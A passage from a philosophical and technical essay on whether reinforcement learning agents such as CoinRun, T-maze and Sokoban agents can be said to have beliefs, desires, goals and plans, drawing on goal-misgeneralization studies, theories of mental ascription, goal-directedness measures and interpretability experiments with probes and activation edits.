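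The CoinRun agents also show that the candidates for desire can differ within one agent. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The actor learned to go in a certain direction but, unlike the critic, did not learn to associate reward with a certain location. The agent may therefore seem to desire the location if we identify desire with the value function, but the direction if we identify it with the policy's disposition. The reward signal points to a third candidate, the coin.

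One could defend the original ascription by saying that the agent wanted the coin but failed to recognise it, or believed that it was always on the right. This has some plausibility, since Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unusual place. But the defence needs evidence of a state that represents the coin and would guide the agent to it if the supposed mistake were corrected. Without such evidence, "it wanted to go right" explains the behaviour more simply.

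Butlin's account of goals implies that the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin fails to achieve its own goal. He compares learning with natural selection, which gives a heart the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners to survive. On his view, a reinforcement learner likewise has the goal of gaining more reward, because its outputs came to be as they are by contributing to reward. The agent falls short of that goal, even though it does exactly what it is trying to do if judged by its present dispositions. Butlin says that his account is not meant to describe having a goal in mind, so it does not support the claim that the agent wanted the coin in that sense.

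Changes to the training can make it more accurate to say that the agent wants the coin. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there.

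*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why rare examples may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a coin is worth 10 and sits at the end of 99 out of 100 training levels. An agent that ignores the coin and always goes to the end misses it only in the remaining level. Its average reward is 9.9, so training for a high average does little to change its behaviour. Its regret on the unusual level, the difference between the reward it got and the most it could have got, is the full 10. The paper proves that training that approximately maximises average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, while training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret cannot. In simple grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find a policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

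A larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), examined whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue. It trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Success in training is weak evidence of what an agent wants, because many goals can lead to the same success.

### Desire and welfare

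If an agent literally wants something, it may matter morally whether the agent gets it. On desire-satisfaction theories of welfare, an agent's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that some existing AI systems could have welfare on these theories. The systems it discusses are language agents, which use a large language model to plan. One of them lived in a simulated town and had the written goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

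The argument does not apply directly to the maze agent, because it has no written goals and its behavior is less varied. But the two philosophers note that many dispositional theories also imply that simpler systems without language have desires. In the abstract of a reply on PhilPeople, Butlin disputes even their main case, objecting that language agents are not obviously agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying a language model.

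Some desire-satisfaction theories require more than a disposition. The philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction to something, not compulsion, contributes to welfare. *AI Wellbeing* considers applying this distinction to machines by counting an agent as genuinely attracted to an action only if it reasons from its basic goals to that action. Rote habits would not count. The model-free maze agent would then have no welfare, while a planning agent that passed the devaluation test might have a little.

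Anyone trying to benefit such an agent would first have to find out what it wants. Giving a CoinRun agent more coins would not benefit it if it only wanted to reach the right-hand end of the level. More reward might not help either, because the agent may not desire the reward that shaped its desires.

According to hedonism, by contrast, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. If pleasure is a kind of feeling, an agent could satisfy all its desires without being any better off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, for example as an experience that its subject wants to continue. That would bring hedonism closer to desire-based theories of welfare, but the agent would still need experiences.

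In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which states of an AI system could be good or bad feelings if the system were conscious. A reward signal is a poor candidate in a simple model-free network because it arrives after the network has processed an observation and produced an action. The reward changes the weights, but it makes no difference to how the network processed that observation. Action values are also doubtful candidates, because they resemble an urge to act more than a feeling about something. Butlin distinguishes being moved by past conditioning to turn left at a junction from evaluating anything as good or bad.

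He takes more seriously the value network of AlphaGo, the program that Hassabis said "thought it was doing well". The network evaluates possible future positions, and those evaluations help the program choose a move. The positions might therefore be good or bad *for* the program, in the way that imagined outcomes can feel good or bad to a person, but only if the program is conscious, and its evaluations do not show that it is.

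Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of suffering, argued in 2014 that present-day reinforcement learners have a very small but nonzero moral importance. He based this on the parallels between their learning and reward learning in animal brains, and on the idea that sentience may come in degrees. He added that even someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to these systems being conscious. On this argument, the maze agent could matter morally without having desires, but how much it matters would depend on how strong the parallels are. They are weak for a learner that stores two action values and cannot distinguish missing food from food that has lost its worth.

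## Ascribing beliefs and desires from behaviour alone

An onlooker who cannot inspect the agent's network sees only the cues the agent receives and the turns it makes. That may be enough to ascribe beliefs and desires to the agent if having them consists in behaving in a certain pattern, because what happens inside the network would then not matter. Several accounts of ascription start from behaviour, though they disagree about whether those ascriptions are true.

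### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even thermostats can have beliefs. He called an ascription *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps people to understand, predict or repair the machine. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. Ascribing beliefs is easiest with machines that people understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful with systems they hardly understand.

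The thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise changes nothing. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no belief about whether the heat is on, or about its own beliefs. McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common. When the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, but the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

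McCarthy assigned sentences to a machine's states and judged the assignment as a whole, rather than defining beliefs by behaviour alone. In a good assignment, the beliefs are largely consistent, include their own obvious consequences and change sensibly with new observations. The machine also does what it believes will achieve its goals. Of two assignments that explain equally much, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, so he would assign none to a stone. For the maze agent, a good assignment would pair "the reward is on the left" with the states the agent is in after a majority of left cues.

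It is doubtful that the thermostat meets McCarthy's own standard of legitimacy. A woman who believes that the room is too cold might fetch a jumper, shut the window or complain, whereas a thermostat with that belief will only signal the furnace. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to answer critics who say that a machine must also do something else before it can have any. This is reasonable for qualities as different as belief and humour, but less convincing for a single belief, because what a person's belief leads her to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. Ascribing the belief gives some of the same information about the thermostat as about the woman, which supports reading it as an analogy more than as a claim that the two are in the same state.

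McCarthy also thought it unlikely that two radically different sets of beliefs would fit a machine of practical interest equally well. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. A maze agent's left and right turns provide as little evidence as a very short message, so more than one set of beliefs may fit them.

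### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what an entity will do by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). An observer works out what the maze agent ought to believe given the cues it has met, and what it ought to want given its training, then predicts that it will do whatever is rational given both. Under what Dennett calls the physical stance, the observer would instead calculate which way the agent will turn from the physical make-up of the computer.

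The intentional stance does not help with everything. Orseau and colleagues point out that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. But a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that the patterns people pick out in this way are real. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Suppose a notebook records the cues and turns in 1,000 runs through the maze. Listing the turns takes 1,000 bits. If the agent went to the side with more cues in all but 20 runs, stating that rule and listing the exceptions takes about 140 bits plus the length of the rule.

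This pattern is real, but the rule mentions only cues and turns. Describing the agent as having beliefs and desires becomes shorter when its behaviour is more varied. Suppose it also discounts cues seen under an unreliable lamp, finds a way round a blocked corridor and stops going to food that has lost its value. Each behaviour would need its own input-output rule, but a few beliefs and desires would be enough to describe them all.

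If Dennett is right, ascribing a belief is serious in one important respect. The ascription can be false, however convenient it is, because the pattern may be absent. But his view also blurs the contrast with courtesy, because he recognises no further fact that separates genuine believers from things that would behave like believers in every circumstance. For him, people, dogs and thermostats differ in how rich their patterns are, so calling the thermostat's belief a mere courtesy could mean only that its pattern is very poor.

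Philosophers who think that belief requires a certain kind of inner process deny that behaviour alone can establish it. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. He thought it obvious that such a machine would have no intelligence. A list for the maze would be much smaller. If six cues appear, each on the left or the right, there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences, so a table with 64 entries can reproduce the agent's turns exactly without weighing any evidence. The table would fail on new tasks because it has no entries for them, so varied tests can address much of the objection in practice. They do not answer it in principle, because a large enough table could cover any finite set of tests.

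### Belief talk as useful pretence

People who think that ascriptions of beliefs and desires are not literally true have to explain why they work so well. Mental fictionalism is the most developed explanation. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon describes it as the view that talking as if mental states exist is useful even if they do not. Kocsis and Pete (2022) criticise Toon's version and Tamás Demeter's in *The Sellarsian Fate of Mental Fictionalism*.

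Toon builds on Kendall Walton's work on make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but still conveys where the town is. Similarly, on Toon's view, people who say that John's desire to go to Madrid made him spend all his savings are pretending that there is a machinery of beliefs and desires inside his head. They still convey that John is in some state, whatever it is, that makes the pretence appropriate, and that this state caused the spending. Toon also retells Sellars's story so that Jones gives the ancestors a useful game instead of a theory.

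Demeter denies that people are pretending when they talk about one another's minds. He thinks they are letting others know how they feel about someone, although they believe they are stating facts. In his view, this talk helps people get along but does not explain behaviour. If he is right, the onlooker who says that the agent wants the reward is expressing her own attitude to the agent.

Kocsis and Pete object to Toon with a dilemma from the philosopher Mark Colyvan. When a metaphor seems to explain something, either people should take it literally or it stands in for a literal explanation. An "angry cloud" can explain why a climber stayed at home, but only because a dark, low thundercloud would explain it too. Toon thinks talk of desires has no such literal replacement, which makes it hard to see how such talk can explain anything. Against Demeter, they argue that a mere code for feelings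 would not need such an elaborate structure of beliefs and desires, and that it would be a mystery why the code predicts behaviour so successfully.

Their own proposal returns to Sellars. They regard everyday talk of the mind as a "proto-theory", which explains behaviour literally but has no scientific laws. It adds no new objects to the world, because it treats thoughts as states of persons. This is more plausible than fictionalism as an account of what people say about one another, but it does not automatically extend to a maze agent, which nobody takes to be a person.

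Fictionalism also gives little support to the view that only machines have beliefs in a merely pretended sense. If talk about John's beliefs is pretence too, it does not distinguish him from the agent. A critic of machine beliefs would do better to take ascriptions literally for people and as pretence for simple agents. Colyvan's dilemma would not then undermine her position, because the maze agent's behaviour has a literal explanation, namely that its state records which side had more cues and this record determines the turn. She would have more difficulty with an agent whose behaviour nobody could explain so briefly, since the supposed pretence would then explain what no one could explain literally.

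The Estonian philosopher Bruno Mölder also starts from ascription but reaches the opposite conclusion, that ascriptions can be literally true. According to the ascription theory in his 2010 book *Mind Ascribed*, having a mental state depends on being correctly ascribed one, so ascriptions need not match separate items inside the head to be true. The theory is most plausible if it concerns what people could correctly ascribe, since otherwise an agent would lose its beliefs whenever nobody was ascribing them.

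Whether the maze agent has beliefs then depends on the standards for a correct ascription. An onlooker can still be wrong, for example by miscounting the cues. But people developed these standards for one another, and the standards may not settle whether something that makes a single turn has beliefs. If they were changed to include such agents, the agents would seem to acquire beliefs without changing at all. A realist will see this as a reason to reject the theory, while its defenders can reply that the new standards would only change what the word "belief" applies to.

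### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by a goal it pursues. Anyone can describe the same system either way, so they compare how well each description predicts its behaviour. The calculation has four steps.

1. The observer lists possible device rules and possible goals, and gives each a weight in advance.
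2. For each rule and each goal, she calculates how probable the observed actions would be. She allows for mistakes, so an agent need not always choose the best action.
3. She averages these probabilities over all the rules to get a figure D, and over all the goals to get a figure A.
4. If she began with even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as A / (A + D).

They tested this with a triangle moving through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

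| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
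| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". Such odds are easy to misread because they compare only the hypotheses on the list. For random movement, the probability of "device" was 0.92, although neither description predicted the moves well. Without hypotheses that allowed a change of goal, the triangle that switched balloons would have scored 92.14 as an agent and would have counted as a device.

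In the T-maze, the descriptions "it turns to the side with more cues" and "it tries to reach the reward" can predict exactly the same turns. Observing the behaviour then doesn't change the odds between them, so the odds depend only on the weight each description was given at the start. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving simpler descriptions more weight, but these two are about equally simple. They say the same of the thermostat, which they call "on the knife edge". They also call the resulting probability subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows.

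The grid experiments show little about belief because they assume that an agent knows where the balloons are. If an agent wrongly expected a balloon somewhere and headed there efficiently, it might well count as a device.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a particular goal. They also start from Dennett's idea that ascribing goals is justified when it helps predict behaviour. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1.

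To predict what a creature with this goal would do, they do not assume that it is perfectly competent. For each level of success, they take the policy that reaches that level while otherwise being as random as possible. In a single decision, this policy chooses an action a with probability

π(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected worth of the action, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β expresses how strongly worth influences the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

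MEG = max over β of E[log π(a) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of actions and E is the average over what the creature actually does. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing would.

For the mouse, the best value of β is about 0.69, which makes the probability of reaching the cheese 0.8. The average log-probability of its choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

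If the number of cues is odd, so that there are no ties, a T-maze agent that always turned to the likelier side would also score 0.69 with respect to the reward, even though the cues sometimes mislead it. It would get the same score with respect to entering the arm with more cues. A high score therefore shows that a goal fits the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent has this goal rather than another that would lead to the same turns.

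An agent that always chose the less likely side would also score 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues treat consistently avoiding something as equally goal-directed as consistently pursuing it. They say it would be easy to add a minus sign for such cases, but the score still would not distinguish an agent that dislikes the reward from one that wants it and misreads the cues.

Researchers can also compute MEG for many possible goals and take the highest score. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area so that more policies reached it. The score for the official goal fell, because reaching the area had become weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest target squares, as an agent trying to reach only those squares would.

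An agent with a low MEG score may still have goals, because the observer may have measured the wrong things. A high score can be trivial, because every policy that never varies its choices is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. The score also depends on the situations in which the observer measures it. During training, the CoinRun agents that later ran past the coin would have looked strongly directed at it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes might distinguish true goals from such spurious ones, but MEG does not include such tests.

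### Work in 2025 and 2026

A low score on a task may come from a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues meant to separate the two. It first measures what a language model can do in simple settings, then how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese. Nothing it does makes cheese more likely, so searching for cheese and wandering get the same score, zero. This is not much of a problem for MEG if zero means only that the observer has no evidence. Their more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later,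 and listing every possibility in advance is impractical. They conclude that the measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

The observer chooses the variables and the candidate goals, but the agent's behaviour then determines the score, so she cannot make it come out as she likes. Because she tests only the goals she has chosen, she can say that the goal of reaching the reward predicts the agent's turns better than chance, but not that it predicts them better than every other goal would.

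An agent's picture of its surroundings may also be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), as summarised in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), proves that such mismatches and changes in the situation strictly limit what an observer can infer about goals. The 2026 paper therefore judges behaviour against both the facts and what the agent internally represents. By this standard, a maze agent that misread the cues and went to the empty arm could still have been pursuing the reward, but an observer who sees only the turn has to guess what the agent represented.

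### One turn, many explanations

Beliefs and desires produce a turn together, so one turn reveals neither of them by itself. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the reward being on the left, and let L and R be what a reward on each side would be worth to it. If it chooses well by its own lights, it turns left when

p × L > (1 − p) × R

With cues that are correct 80% of the time, two left cues make p about 0.94. If L and R are both 1, the comparison is 0.94 against 0.06, and the agent turns left. A second agent ignores the cues, so its p stays at 0.5, but it values a reward on the left at 2 and one on the right at 1. The comparison is then 1 against 0.5, and this agent also turns left. An onlooker who sees only one turn cannot tell whether the agent is confident that the reward is on the left or values a reward there more.

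She can tell them apart by changing the cues. After two right cues, the first agent's probability for "left" falls to 0.06 and it turns right, while the other agent still turns left.

More subtle differences survive this test. Let d be the number of left cues minus the number of right cues. Each left cue multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by 4, and each right cue divides them by 4, so the agent turns left when

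(starting odds) × 4ᵈ × (L / R) > 1

One agent might start with even odds that a reward is on the left or the right, but value a reward on the left twice as much. Another might value both sides equally, but start out thinking that the reward is twice as likely to be on the left. For both, probability times value starts out twice as high on the left, so they make the same turn after every sequence of cues. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change something that affects only probability or only value. For example, she could show the agent a reward in each arm, so that probability no longer matters. The agent that values the left reward more would go left, and the other would have no reason to choose either side.

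The onlooker also has to know how the agent uses the cues. Suppose an agent multiplies the odds of a reward on one side by 4 for each cue pointing there, and values a reward on the left 8 times as much as one on the right. It turns left unless right cues outnumber left cues by at least two. An agent that multiplies the odds by only 2, and values a reward on the left about 2.8 times as much, behaves the same way. The onlooker can infer the stronger preference only by assuming that the agent weighs the cues correctly, which is an assumption about its rationality.

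Inconsistent choices can help an observer infer what an agent prefers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from choices. These methods commonly assume that small random influences, which the observer cannot see, affect the choice. This leads to a formula of the same form as the one in MEG. How often an agent turns left then indicates how much better it rates the left. If β is 1 and p is 0.94, an agent that values a reward on either side at 1 turns left in about 71% of runs. If it values a reward on the left at 2 instead, it turns left in about 86%. An observer can infer the preference from these figures only if the agent's mistakes follow the formula and the observer is right about p.

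Such methods can be useful without identifying a unique set of preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved global route quality by 16–24%. They also stress that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ascribing these preferences is useful in McCarthy's sense, but that does not show that the travellers have them.

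### Why an assumption about rationality remains

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour requires assumptions about its rationality, however much of that behaviour is observed. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, because for each one some planner would produce that same behaviour.

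Applied to the T-maze, their argument allows at least four explanations of an agent that always turns to the likelier side.

- It wants the reward and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the reward and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these turns regardless of what it wants.
- It wants to make exactly these turns, for their own sake.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so the explanation that the agent tries to avoid the reward and fails is about as simple as the explanation that it seeks the reward. The explanations that it wants nothing, or wants only to make the turns it actually made, are close to the simplest possible.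 Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable". They also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanations people would accept for human behaviour are more complicated than these degenerate ones.

This weakens McCarthy's hope that preferring ascriptions with fewer beliefs would help to select a good one. People often agree about what others want, but Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by shared assumptions that people did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational.

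Dennett can answer some of these rival explanations because his intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational. On that assumption, saying that an agent "wants" to avoid a reward it unfailingly goes after misuses the word. This is a good reason to reject the reversed explanation, since nobody would describe a person that way without special evidence. The assumption helps less when an agent is only partly rational, because the observer must then decide which departures from the ideal are mistakes and which are unusual preferences.

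Suppose two cues appear on the left and then one on the right, and the agent turns right. Used correctly, the cues give a probability of 0.8 that the reward is on the left. The agent may give too much weight to the latest cue and so believe that the reward is on the right. Or it may estimate the probability correctly but also value turning towards the latest cue. If the reward and turning towards the latest cue are each worth 1 to the agent, turning left is worth 0.8 and turning right is worth 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so it would also turn right.

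Increasing the reward can distinguish the two explanations. With a reward of 10, turning left is worth 8 to the agent with the unusual preference and turning right is worth 2 + 1 = 3, so it now turns left. The agent with the mistaken belief still turns right. The test works only if the agent can learn that the reward has grown and its fondness for the latest cue does not grow too. The test cannot be used on a model-free agent with fixed weights and no signal for the size of the reward. If that agent's network also has no separate states for probability and worth, there may be no fact about whether a mistaken belief or an unusual preference explains the turn.

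## Reading beliefs and plans from an agent's internal states

Someone who sees only which way the maze agent turns cannot tell whether its network has separate states for how likely a reward is and how much it is worth. A researcher with a copy of the network can look for those states by recording every activation, changing one and running the agent through the same maze again. If she claims that a certain state records which side had more cues, the result may show that she is wrong, even if her description is convenient. Looking inside the network can therefore provide evidence for statements about the agent's beliefs or plans that might otherwise be only a manner of speaking. The strength of that evidence depends on how she tests the state and exactly what she claims about it.

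### Decoding a feature and testing its use

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier. Suppose the T-maze agent's state is a list of 32 numbers. The researcher sends the agent through 1,000 mazes, saves the list just before each turn, and labels it "left" or "right" according to which side had more cues. A linear probe has its own list of 32 weights for each label. It multiplies each number in the state by the matching weight and adds up the results:

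score for label k = wₖ · g

Here g is the agent's internal state and wₖ is the list of weights for label k. The probe picks the label with the higher score. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible, but does not change the agent's network. The researcher then tests the probe on new runs.

High probe accuracy shows that the state contains information about which side is leading. The network may not have computed that feature, though, because a probe with many weights can compute it from other information in the state. Researchers therefore compare the probe with a second one trained on the agent's raw observations or on the states of a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes probes that recovered the board position from a network trained on the game Othello, while similar probes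 failed on a randomly initialised network.

Even when a probe passes this check, the agent may not use what the probe decodes. Suppose the part of the maze agent's network that chooses the turn reads d, the number of left cues minus the number of right cues. The network also contains m, a copy of d that nothing reads. A probe can decode the leading side perfectly from either number, so the researcher has to intervene to find out which one the agent uses. Changing only d from 2 to −2 makes the agent turn right instead of left, while changing only m in the same way has no effect. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) likewise distinguishes between establishing that a property is present, which a probe does, and the causal claim that the network uses it.

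Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its behaviour. A convincing edit has to produce the particular change that the researcher predicted, and do so more often than a random edit of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that an edit should also be selective, changing the targeted information without corrupting the rest of the state.

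### The mouse and the cheese

An early experiment of this kind used the simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese near the upper right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) first examined the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the corner in some mazes and the cheese in others. Three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

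The researchers then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. By visual inspection, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

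In a simpler test, they set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But it was hard to steer the mouse to some places, particularly those far from its usual route to the upper right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

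Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the edits could equally have changed something like a belief about where the cheese was, without changing the mouse's interest in cheese. Belief and desire are therefore hard to separate inside the network too. To separate them, a researcher would need another edit that changed how much the cheese was worth without changing its recorded location.

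### A Sokoban agent that plans

A plan is harder to find in a network than a location. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks round a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Their version has an 8 × 8 grid, four boxes and four targets.

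The agent is model-free. Most definitions of planning in the field assume an explicit model of the environment, so Bush and colleagues used a looser definition. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Their agent has a recurrent network with three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The researchers trained it on 250 million steps of play. Earlier work had shown that networks of this type solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

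Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of two things for each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and if so, from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and if so, in which direction.

Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the agent had finished the level. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe for one square had only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it could not do much computation of its own.

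On most squares the correct label is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would often be right. The researchers therefore scored each label separately and averaged the five scores. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given the board. Adding the memory for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores the information about each square in the memory for that square.

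When the researchers drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short path appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks.

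None of this shows that the agent follows the arrows. To test that, Bush and colleagues edited the memory. For a given square, they added the probe's weights for the label they wanted:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test edits to the agent's own path and 200 to test edits to the path of a box. The table gives the success rates, with edits based on random probes for comparison.

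| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's path | Box's path, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's path are strong in every layer. For the box's path, they are strong in the third layer but weaker in the first, where random edits also worked almost a third of the time. The effects of random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked well by chance. After a successful edit, the decoded arrows often changed too, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan rather than just being forced to deviate from its old one.

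The researchers also saved copies of the network during the first 50 million training steps. The copies that benefited from extra time were those in which probes could decode both kinds of label well. This is only a correlation, but it would be a surprising one if the agent did not use the decoded states to plan.

Bush and colleagues call their evidence on how plans form qualitative and note that the plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow. They also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

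"Plan" suits these states better than "belief" does, even though the label "a box will be pushed up off this square" is worded as a forecast. When the researchers changed the state, the agent pushed the box the new way, much as a person acts differently after changing her intention. This made the label true, so the agent was not left with a false forecast. To find a state more like a belief, the researchers would need one that tracked something outside the agent's control and led to a mistake when they changed it.

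### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in more detail in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found a representation that affected the agent's behaviour and predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this behaviour.

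Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected every channel of such a network without using probes. They found that many channels each represent one direction. If a "right" channel has a high activation at some square, a box that reaches that square will go right. When they removed what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

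They also explained how a plan grows. Some of the network's learned weights copy activity from one square to the next in a channel's direction. One set extends a path forwards from a box, and another extends it backwards from a target. Walls add negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The weights therefore contain the part of a model of the game that represents where a move leads, although nobody trained the network to predict that. Butlin's account of acting for reasons concerns systems that search ahead with a model, and this network is close to being one.

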